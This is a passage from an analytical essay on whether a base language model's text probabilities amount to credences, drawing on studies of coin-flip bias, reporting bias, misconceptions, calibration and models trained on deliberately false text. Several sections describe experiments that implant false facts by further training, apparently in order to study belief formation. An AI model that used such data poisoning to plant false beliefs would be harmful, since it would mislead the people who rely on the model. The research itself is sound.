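If no such representation exists, the average is the only candidate for the model's belief about the Wall. That does not make it a belief, since it is still a prediction of what people write, and Herrmann and Levinstein would say that attributing beliefs to such a model is not much help. The model might still contain all the information needed to answer correctly. It could have learned that astronomers say no and that people who compile amazing facts say yes, without representing that the astronomers are right. A user could get the correct answer by asking the model to continue an astronomer's article, but the user would have to decide that astronomers are the people to trust.

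## Where text probabilities depart from the facts

The Great Wall figures are invented, but researchers have measured how far the text probabilities of real models differ from the facts. These differences can arise because writers are mistaken, because they prefer to write about unusual things, or because a model predicts text badly. Only the last cause is a fault in the model as a predictor of text.

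### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models 50 unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They measured the probabilities that "heads" and "tails" would come next and rescaled them to sum to 1. Every model favoured heads, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

They then added a statement of how often the coin lands heads, varying the percentage from 0 to 100. The base models generally still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, regardless of the stated percentage. A model that always gives 70% is off by 20 percentage points for a fair coin and by 50 for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it is exactly right only by luck. Instruction-trained versions of the models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never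 land heads.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same text, and found no substantial improvement between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Showing the models sample flips from the biased coin helped more than stating its bias. Three flips reduced the error a good deal, but even a hundred did not remove it, and the 12-billion-parameter model was mostly further off than the smaller Pythia models. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so today's largest base models may do better, though the Pythia results don't suggest that size alone would help.

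The coin example is unusually easy to interpret because the right credence is known. Someone who accepts that a coin lands heads 20% of the time should have a credence of 0.2 in heads on the next flip. No popular misconception about coins complicates the comparison. Gupta and colleagues also checked that other endings, such as the coin landing on its edge, had low probability, so the many ways of wording an answer can't explain much of any departure from 0.2.

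Models can also state the right number. *OptimismBench* (2026) gave 16 models from eight providers scenarios that mentioned a base rate, and all 16 reported it correctly. None of them was a base model, but the instruction-trained models in the coin experiment still leaned towards heads. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models described lopsided distributions well but could not produce answers that followed them.

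The lean towards heads probably comes from the training text. Some of the models' vocabularies have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that "tails" appears less often. If writers have seen fair coins land but report heads 2.33 times as readily as tails, 70% of their reports will say heads. The same habit can be applied to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time:

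$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.33}{0.2 \times 2.33 + 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

A good predictor of such writers would therefore lower its probability of heads from 70% to 37% on reading that the coin favours tails. The base models' predictions hardly changed. Reporting habits can explain why the models favour heads, but not why a statement about the coin makes so little difference. Writers who make up a coin flip might ignore the odds they have just given, but that would explain the result only if they wrote nearly all the text of this kind. More likely, the models had not learned how such a statement affects what people write next.

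### What writers leave out

People tend not to write down what everyone knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called the resulting gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

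People write about murders more than about breathing. Gordon and Van Durme explain this by saying that writers want to interest readers and tell them something they don't already know. This can happen even when every sentence is true. If everyone learned the facts about the Great Wall, the popular error about it would disappear from new text, but well-informed people would still write about murders more than about breathing.

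In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models inherit this bias. They had people rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with books and with models. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Objects with one typical colour have a colour word in front of them 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour. Writers have little reason to call a carrot orange, but may well need to say what colour a car is.

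The models completed sentences such as "Most bananas are". For the 198 objects with one typical colour, GPT-2 picked that colour 40% of the time, and the best of the other text-only models 43%. Choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in the books is right 44% of the time. The models were no better than counting phrases, even though Paik and colleagues tried several sentences for each object and kept the best result.

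The writers' aims explain the counts, but they don't fully explain the models' mistakes. Someone who writes "Most bananas are" is about to describe the usual banana, so a good text predictor should expect "yellow" there even if "green banana" is the more common phrase. Larger models learn this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same objects with the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color". With five worked examples in the context, the largest GPT-3 model named the right colour for 82% of the single-colour objects and the largest PaLM for 81%, while the smallest GPT-3 model did so for 20%. Only one of the ten PaLM errors they examined was a clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red. The others came from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was made.

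As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its colour predictions moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the phrase counts. Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models can overcome at least this simple kind of reporting bias. They also mention that the models may instead have learned from longer passages, which the phrase counts miss. Either way, the small models' errors came mostly from what they had not learned. The larger models also had only text to learn about fruit from, but they made better use of it.

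*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found a subtler error in tests on 154 English and 57 Mandarin sentence pairs. Models do not reliably give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones when the possible event is unusual and the words in the impossible one are closely related. Their earlier success at this task may have depended largely on how typical the events were and how well the words went together. It is hard to say what a perfect text predictor would do on such pairs, since fantasy writers describe impossible events and few people describe dull, unlikely ones.

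Reporting bias threatens the assent ratio less than it threatens other ways of inferring a credence from text. Someone who describes a banana may mention only that it is green, but someone who answers the question "Are most bananas green?" will say no. A question gives people a reason to state the obvious, but it doesn't help when their beliefs are false.

### Popular misconceptions

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The larger models they tested generally repeated more of the popular falsehoods than the smaller ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) describes this result as consistent with a training objective that "carries no prior toward truth".

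This is compatible with the colour results, where larger models were more accurate, because in both cases the larger models may have been predicting people's answers better. Better prediction makes a model more accurate about the colour of bananas, since people say they are yellow, but it can make a model less accurate about the Great Wall, since people often repeat the myth. If so, the errors in TruthfulQA come from writers' mistakes in the data rather than from the model lacking the correct information.

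TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so a recent base model may have been trained on the test itself, along with many pages that debunk the same myths. A high score would show that the model predicts corrections in the context of the test's questions, but it might still predict the myths in other contexts.

Gordon and Van Durme give an older example of how errors enter text-based statistics. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. The false claim makes up 28% of the total, close to the invented Great Wall figure. Some of the 126 may come from denials that Knext misread, and others from inaccurate or fantastical texts. It would be a mistake to treat the 28% as Knext's confidence that the Sun goes round the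 Earth.

### Changing the share of falsehood

If text probabilities follow what people write, adding false text should change them even when the facts stay the same. Krestnikov tested this by training networks from scratch on mathematics problems, so the false solutions were known exactly and no earlier training could affect the results. In one set of experiments, the errors followed a single wrong rule for each type of problem. When correct and false solutions were equally common, a network of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 49% of the two solutions' combined probability. When 60% of the solutions were false, the networks gave the higher probability to the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, in 90% of pairs.

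Random errors behaved differently. For these, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors that the program generating them could have made.

| False solutions per correct one | Correct share if the network matched the text | Measured correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

The networks favored correct solutions somewhat more than those solutions' share of the text would predict, presumably because a network can learn the rule behind correct solutions but can't predict random mistakes. This preference held in networks of up to 3 billion parameters, though most of the smallest ones didn't show it.

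These results count heavily against reading the average as a credence in the mathematics. Someone who knew only that half the solutions followed one consistent rule and the other half were scattered errors could reasonably be almost certain which half to trust. A perfect predictor of the text would still give the correct solutions 50%. The trained network gave them 56%, which is far closer to their share of the text than to the confidence the evidence warranted.

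In real text, slips of arithmetic and misremembered dates vary, so they take some probability from the truth but split it among many wrong answers. A popular misconception is more like Krestnikov's single wrong rule, because the people who hold it all give the same answer. In a further experiment, Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Networks trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true version the higher probability in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

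A model's predictions about a fact are harder to change if it has already learned that fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-established facts, varying the share of it that was false. The false claims included that the capital of France is Marseille and that the fastest animal is the tiger. The researchers wrote the claims in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

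| Share of the added text that was false | Responses that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, gave ambiguous responses about 25 to 35% of the time throughout. More false text mostly turned right answers into wrong ones and did not make the responses more ambiguous. Even entirely false text left many answers unchanged, probably because the original training still had some influence. The percentages are shares of responses, not the probability a model gives to one answer. Individual answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then flip abruptly, whereas a smooth average over authors should change gradually.

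Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows that the effect of false text depends greatly on where one looks for it. They gave eight models 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and gave matched copies the true statements. The models given false statements assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one as the end of a simple sentence in 96 to 100% of cases.

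The models then played a guessing game that never appeared in training. A model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The false training raised the rate at which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The increase was small partly because the rule can correct one wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false capital on only 42% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% after truthful training. Training on a thousand copies of a sentence had taught the models to complete that sentence, but had not changed most of their outputs when the same fact was worded differently.

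Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. Facebook posts from January 2020 claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which such posts made up 1.76% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. A small share of a corpus can dominate its coverage of a topic if little of the remaining text deals with that topic.

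### Text that says it is false

In an ideal author mixture, a false claim in a document labelled as fiction or debunking would inform predictions about similar documents but hardly affect the answer to a plain factual question. Real models do not always make this distinction. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that further training on documents that flag a claim as false can make models treat the claim as true.

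According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the warning many times, or were presented as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source. One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran was a champion sprinter, and the trained models predicted that he would beat a fairly fast amateur "by a massive margin". When the documents included specific corrections, such as the name of the real Olympic champion, the models affirmed the six false claims less often, but still 39.9% of the time on average. In a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers recalled rough early tests with retracted scientific papers. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, even though it could say that the paper had been retracted when asked about the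 study itself.

The author average does not predict these errors, because writers who call a claim false do not assert it elsewhere. A model that learns the claim from them is therefore worse at predicting text, as well as a worse guide to the facts. The way a text signals its unreliability also seems to matter. *gabeorosan's shortform*, an informal follow-up, reports that simply stating that a document was false had little effect on how far the model took up its claims, while naming a well-known fiction author as its source reduced this considerably. A possible reason is that web text contains many novels with an author's name on them, but few documents that begin by saying that everything in them is false.

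Ordinary fiction may therefore do less harm than the main objection suggests. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about invented events. The model became better at predicting answers about those events, but its predictions on real trivia changed much as they did when it trained on ordinary web text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things such as Hogwarts are "real or fictional" and compared the probabilities of the two words. The original Qwen3 8B separated real from fictional things well, but models trained on thousands of documents asserting one false fact lost much of this ability. Those documents presented the falsehood as news or textbook material and did not mark it as invented.

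The missing experiment would train models on text that differs only in how much fiction it contains, then test them on factual claims. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) comes close by comparing two BERT models, an older design that fills in missing words. Training on fiction improved the prediction of words such as "you" and "could" in Wikipedia articles, but the study did not test whether claims were true.

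### A poor credence or none

A defender of the credence view can reply that all these errors show only that a model's credences are poor. Someone who thinks planes crash more often than motorcycles because the news is full of plane crashes still has a credence, though a bad one, and the defender can ask why we should hold a language model to a higher standard.

This is a fair reply to some of the results. The small models that got the colours of objects wrong resemble a badly informed person, and larger models corrected most of the mistakes. Krestnikov's single wrong rule also partly supports the defender. A reader who had only two sets of solutions, equally common and equally systematic, and could not check them would have little reason to prefer either, so a credence of 0.5 would be sensible.

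The coin is a harder case for the defender. A person with a mistaken credence of 0.7 in heads would change it on learning from a trusted source that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. The base models' probability for "heads" stayed roughly the same when they were given this information. The defender might say that the models barely respond to evidence or did not take in the statement, but if a model can repeat the 20% figure and still gives "heads" a probability of 0.7, the 20% figure is the better candidate for its credence. Similarly, a novelist who knows that coins are fair may still have most of the coins in her books land heads, and this would not show that she has a mistaken opinion about coins.

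Training also pushes the probability of "heads" in the wrong direction, as it does with the Great Wall. If "heads" follows 70% of such sentences in the training text, log loss is lowest at 0.7, and more training on the same kind of text would move a model away from 0.5, the correct credence for a fair coin. Wagner and Abend make the related point that removing the tendency towards heads from token probabilities would require changing the data or the loss. Better evidence about its subject should improve a credence that is merely poor, but here even perfect knowledge of coins would leave the best prediction at 0.7.

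The lean towards heads would be a poor credence about coins, but the way training corrects it suggests that it isn't a credence about coins. It may be quite accurate as a prediction about sentences. The failure to respond to a stated bias is an error on either reading, since a better predictor of text would also have adjusted its probabilities. Researchers could distinguish the two readings by counting how often "heads" and "tails" follow sentences like these in Pythia's training text, with and without a statement of the odds.

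## What good calibration on factual questions shows

The credence view fits ordinary quiz questions much better than coin flips or popular myths, because a base model's probability for an answer often matches how frequently such answers are right. This match is called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. People want credences to be calibrated, but it is not obvious why an average over what people write would be.

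### From lettered options to free answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's base models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability of each letter as the probability of that answer. Using letters avoids surface-form competition, in which probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but it got significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

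OpenAI reported a similar result for GPT-4 in 2023. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reprints the charts.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same comparison for six newer open models on MMLU, a test of broad academic knowledge. It sorts the probabilities into ten bands and averages the gap between the probability and the share of right answers in each band. This calibration error was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the instruction-trained versions in their usual chat format, although those versions got more questions right.

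They also showed the models a possible answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The probabilities the base models gave to the word "true" had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.19, while the percentages they wrote out had errors of 0.17 to 0.52. The token probabilities were better calibrated than the written percentages, which Wagner and Abend recommend using, and the same was true for the instruction-trained versions.

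Lettered options require a list of possible answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) let models answer freely. They put five solved examples before each question and sampled fifty responses at temperature 1, where samples follow the model's own probabilities. They then grouped the responses by meaning, usually using a second language model, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the fraction of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.70, and a calibrated model's leading answer is right on about 70% of the questions with that confidence.

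They did this in more than 650 experiments, using models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test factual knowledge, and SimpleQA's questions were hard for OpenAI's models. The other two are GSM8K, which has school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly math competition problems.

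| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A word or phrase, or one sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning, on mathematics | Underconfident |
| Instruction-trained | Any of the three | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. They answered fewer questions correctly, but their answers were also more scattered, which made their confidence lower too. When base models reasoned step by step about school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more frequent than the next, so their confidence was too low.

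The good results are for short answers to questions of a familiar kind, and they do not hold for every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on labelling the purpose of a user's request without solved examples. Three base models had calibration errors of 0.17, 0.22 and 0.40, and their instruction-trained versions were better calibrated, though in five other pairs the base model was better. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that calibration also worsens as a text gets longer. The model's uncertainty matches its log loss at first but then grows too large, because the model builds on its own small errors.

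### Why training on text produces calibration

As the scoring argument showed, log loss is lowest when a model matches the true distribution of text, but no real network does this. Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration with the weaker assumption that training removes errors that are easy to correct.

Suppose that, on all the questions where a model's confidence is 70%, its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. On those questions the model could multiply the probability of every response in the leading group by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. Its confidence would become

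$$q(\tau) = \frac{0.7\,e^{\tau}}{0.7\,e^{\tau} + 0.3}$$

The adjustment leaves the relative probabilities of different wordings alone, so it affects the log loss only through the question of whether the recorded answer is in the leading group. That part of the expected loss is

$$L(\tau) = -0.6 \ln q(\tau) - 0.4 \ln\big(1 - q(\tau)\big), \qquad L'(0) = 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$$

The slope at the starting point equals the confidence minus the accuracy. Since this is positive, a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The best factor is about 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and the loss from 0.696 to 0.673. If the model had been right 70% of the time, the slope would have been zero and no such adjustment would have helped.

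Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, even when the factor may depend on the confidence. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler version, which separates the responses above a certain probability from those below it. In this version too, the slope of the loss is the size of the miscalibration.

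The theorem does not show that training finds the improvement. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to change its probabilities for the first token, before the wording of the answer is set. To do that, it must in some sense already represent how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that base models are calibrated where they can easily predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. For this part of the argument, they have proved only related, weaker claims.

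They also tested this by adding a small set of trainable parameters to base models of five sizes and training them to predict which answers the original model would give to school mathematics problems. Where the prediction was accurate, the original model was generally well calibrated. The prediction was inaccurate for step-by-step reasoning, as one would expect, since a model that has to work out an answer can't easily predict it beforehand.

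The explanation also fits what happens after pretraining. One version of Mistral 7B was trained further with log loss on sample conversations, and its calibration stayed fairly good. Another version then went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the responses that people prefer, and became significantly miscalibrated. Direct preference optimization does not penalize overconfidence the way log loss does.

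### Calibrated to a wrong answer key

The 60% in this example is how often the model's leading answer matches the answer recorded after the question, whether or not the recorded answer is true. In TriviaQA and SimpleQA, nearly all the recorded answers are true because people checked them. Only because of that checking is a model calibrated to those answers also calibrated to the facts.

Suppose a trivia website has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and answers 800 of them correctly. The other 200 are about popular misconceptions, and the website repeats the misconception every time, for example by saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A model trained on many such websites predicts the website's answer with 0.90 confidence on every question and matches it 90% of the time in both groups.

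| Questions | Number | Confidence | Agrees with the website | Agrees with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| Popular misconceptions | 200 | 0.90 | 90% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 90% | 74% |

The model is perfectly calibrated to the website. Against the facts, it is overconfident by 16 percentage points overall, and on the misconceptions it is 90% confident and wrong nine times out of ten. Further training on the same text would not correct this. If someone lowered its confidence to 74% on every question, to match its true accuracy, its expected loss on that text would rise from 0.33 to 0.41, and training would push the confidence back up to 90%.

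Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model that can tell two sets of questions apart should be calibrated on each separately. This makes no difference here because the model is already calibrated to the website on the misconceptions alone.

They accept that their theory covers only questions and answers that resemble the training text. They did not test TruthfulQA, but say they would expect different results on it because it consists of common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues likewise assume error-free training text when they prove that base models make mistakes. They add that real corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may repeat. Kadavath and colleagues say their standard is accepted truth in the wider world, "i.e. according to humans".

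Even carefully made answer keys are not perfect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines GPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, and finds that a minority of its questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer marked correct. On one of them, the models consistently chose an answer other than the listed one. A researcher who trusted the key would count this as overconfidence.

### The authors a quiz selects

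The prompts in these experiments are strong evidence about who is writing. Someone who sets a quiz would write five trivia questions in a row, each with its correct answer, and then leave a sixth for the reader, but a novelist seldom would. The answers that follow therefore come from a much narrower group of authors than the web as a whole.

The Great Wall example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose careful writers, careless repeaters, and writers of fiction and jokes answer an ordinary trivia question correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5. After five correct answers in the context, their shares change from 60%, 25% and 15% to 91%, 8% and 1%, and the probability of "yes" to the Great Wall question falls from 0.31 to 0.10. After five wrong answers, it would rise to 0.55. A calibration experiment that asked this question after five correct answers would test the 0.10.

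*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) reports that incorrect examples in the prompt consistently made models worse at classification tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Given incorrect examples, the base model GPT-J did better with all its layers after the sixteenth switched off, which suggests that the later layers were changing a better answer to fit the examples. Some of this effect may be unrelated to the model's predictions about authors. When the examples swap the labels "positive" and "negative", the model could simply be predicting a text in which the two words have swapped meanings.

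The question also affects the choice of author. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes a classifier that used the internal activations of Alpaca, an instruction-trained model, before it began to answer a question, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier did no better than chance when Alpaca had read only the instruction, which was the same for every question, and did best once Alpaca had read the whole question. One interpretation is that a question's style, or a false assumption in it, indicates what sort of person will answer.

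The multiple-choice format may explain why Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, the test that Nakkiran and colleagues expected to be an exception. A list of lettered options that includes both a myth and its correction looks like an exam, and people who write exams usually know about the myth. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones in the test's original format, but Kadavath and colleagues found that they did not in this one.

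Someone who holds the credence view could therefore say that the model's credence is the probability it gives in a quiz. This is reasonable and gives a better number for the Great Wall, but it abandons the claim about the average over all authors, because the user has chosen to trust quiz-setters. To support that claim, researchers would have to measure calibration on the same questions in a representative sample of the contexts in which people write about such things, including stories, arguments and advertisements.

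### From many questions to one

Calibration is a property of a whole set of probabilities and doesn't determine any single one of them. For example, two models could give the same answers to 100 questions with different confidences and both be perfectly calibrated. One has a confidence of 0.9 on the first 50 questions, where 90% of the answers are right, and 0.5 on the rest, where half are right. The other has a confidence of 0.7 throughout, and 70% of all the answers are right. Calibration alone therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.7 on a question from the first half. Even a model that gives each of four lettered options a probability of 0.25 on every question is perfectly calibrated, though its probabilities don't indicate which option is right. Log loss is lower for the more discriminating model (0.51 against 0.61 in the example), so training pushes beyond calibration, but good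 calibration in an experiment doesn't show how much further a model has got.

Errors can also cancel within a group. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in its answers to 100 questions, 90 ordinary and 10 about popular myths. If it is right on 75% of the ordinary questions and 25% of the myths, it is right on 70% overall. A calibration chart would look perfect at 0.7, although 0.7 is far too high for the answers about myths. Datasets with few myths will hardly reveal the problem.

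Nakkiran and colleagues' result also concerns only the leading answer to each question. If a model gives "Paris" 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and "Marseille" 0.1, their experiment tests only the 0.7. They explain that calibration of the whole distribution over many possible answers is too much to expect in general. So for open questions, the result is not evidence that the low probabilities a model gives to claims are calibrated.

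The probability for a single answer can also vary with details irrelevant to its truth. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asked two chatbots equivalent questions about the same fixed answers, and their confidence changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the model and the wording. For 4 to 9% of answers, it changed by at least 0.2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models gave the word "true" a probability 0.16 higher, on average, when an answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it came from the user. Base models may be steadier, but different wordings could each give good calibration across thousands of questions and still give different probabilities on a particular question.

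Taking more samples does not solve this. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, one chatbot made nine errors on the TriviaQA questions that the experimenters checked by hand. For four of them, three further samples all repeated the same wrong answer, so an experimenter who measured confidence by agreement between samples would have recorded complete certainty in those four answers.

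### Where the average can serve as a credence

The best reply for a defender of the credence view is that popular myths are rare. On most factual matters, nearly everyone who answers a question gives the right answer, so the text probability and the world probability should almost coincide. The earlier formula, in which $t$ is the probability that a claim is true and $r$ and $f$ are the rates at which people affirm it if it is true and if it is false, makes this precise. The text probability $m$ differs from $t$ by

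$$m - t = (1-t)\,f - t\,(1-r)$$

so it is never more than $f$ above $t$ or more than $1-r$ below it. If people get a matter wrong 2% of the time whichever way the facts lie, the two probabilities are always within 0.02 of each other, and the average is a perfectly usable credence.

For example, people who write down a birthday mostly know the date, so there is little disagreement among authors to average over. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over the calendar, this reflects its uncertainty about which date they will write. Kalai and colleagues prove that this uncertainty leads to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should give a false date in at least about 20% of cases, because it produces dates in proportion to their probability. But the probabilities are sensible, since anyone who didn't know a stranger's birthday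 should also give each date a credence of about 1 in 365.

The calibration results support the defender here. Suppose a model is calibrated to the text, but a tenth of the answers people write to trivia questions are wrong, independently of what the model predicts. On questions where its confidence is 0.90, the model would be right only a little more than 81% of the time, so it would be overconfident when scored against a correct answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such overconfidence in base models that gave short answers. This is probably because the text that such prompts call up is mostly right about trivia, although it is also possible that several errors happen to cancel across many models and datasets.

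The coincidence is therefore real, and it probably covers many dull facts, such as national capitals, book authors and chemical symbols. Few people have a reason to lie or joke about these, and those who don't know them can look them up. The coincidence is weakest where many people share an error, where experts are divided or mistaken, and where somebody profits from a false answer. For the Great Wall, $f$ was about 0.3, so the average could be off by about 0.3.

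The author-averaged text probability also fails as a credence for claims that are almost certainly false, even if hardly anyone gets them wrong. Suppose that 1% of the people who answer the question say, as a joke, that the Moon is made of cheese. The text probability is then 0.01, which differs from the correct credence by only about 0.01. But somebody with a credence of 0.01 should accept a bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Moon is made of cheese, and would lose it every time. The jokes keep the text probability at 0.01, while a reasonable credence can be a million times lower. The average is therefore usable for deciding what is probably true, but not for judging remote risks.

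A user also can't tell from the number alone whether a question is one of the easy ones. To tell, they need some idea of how people come to write about the subject. That is simple for a chemical symbol, since nearly everyone copies it from a reliable table, but for a medical or political claim it may be as hard as finding out whether the claim is true.

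## Whether the average behaves like one body of opinion

A person's credences can be badly wrong and still be coherent. Someone who thinks the Great Wall is probably visible from the Moon should also think it probably isn't invisible from there. She should give roughly the same answer however the question is worded, and she should reconsider if an astronaut says he looked for the Wall and couldn't see it. Calibration tests don't check for any of this, because they compare answers with the facts and not with one another.

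### The choice of question

To read the average off a base model, you have to pick a question, and each wording weights the possible authors differently. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, measured how much the wording matters in a task from insurance law. In one of their 138 scenarios, a man's car insurance covers damage to accessories, and a minor accident damages his GPS device. The model has to judge whether the policy covers the loss, as ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". The researchers tested each scenario with nine versions of the question. Some reversed the order of "yes or no", some asked whether the man was *not* covered, some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two offered lettered options. They added up the probabilities of the tokens for each answer and took the answer with the larger total as the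 model's judgment.

None of the seven base models judged any scenario the same way under all nine wordings. With Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of them, three or four wordings contradicted the rest in 101 of the 138 scenarios. Asking whether the model agreed that the man was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was, shifted the share of scenarios it judged covered by 44 percentage points. The eight models with further training did little better, with all nine wordings producing the same judgment in only nine of 1,104 cases.

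These counts make the instability look worse than the probabilities would, because a move from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a reversal. They also reflect response patterns that have little to do with insurance. A model that always answered "yes" and chose option A would judge the man covered on five of the nine wordings and not covered on the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the scenarios.

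Negation lowers accuracy much more than other changes of wording do. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy ranged from 67.6 to 71.4% across five affirmative forms of a question, but from 29.2 to 58.4% across the negated forms. Some of this instability is error. A perfect predictor of text would also change its answer somewhat with the wording, because different people ask different questions, but it would not mistake "not covered" for "covered".

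The base models also predicted people's opinions poorly. About 30 people judged each insurance scenario. Even with the wording that worked best for it, Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities explained only a quarter of the variation in the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered.

### Averaging over wordings

One remedy is to ask the question in many ways and combine the answers. Smolin and Wilder do something similar, inferring one hidden number from a model's responses to 16 prompts. In the most capable models, a single request for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full set. It recovered much less in weaker models, which also treated equivalent prompts differently. They often acted only at a higher inferred belief when the same payoffs were presented as a bet. Combining prompts therefore adds least when the prompts agree, and when they disagree it is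 less clear that they all measure the same thing.

For a base model, giving each wording $w$ a weight $\pi(w)$ produces

$$\sum_w \pi(w)\,P(\text{“Yes”} \mid w) = \sum_w \pi(w) \sum_a p(a \mid w)\,p(\text{“Yes”} \mid a, w)$$

which is another average over authors, with weights that depend on the experimenter's list. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.20 after "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" and 0.60 after "Did you know that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon?" Equal weights give 0.40. A list with three questions like the plain one and one like the excited one gives 0.30.

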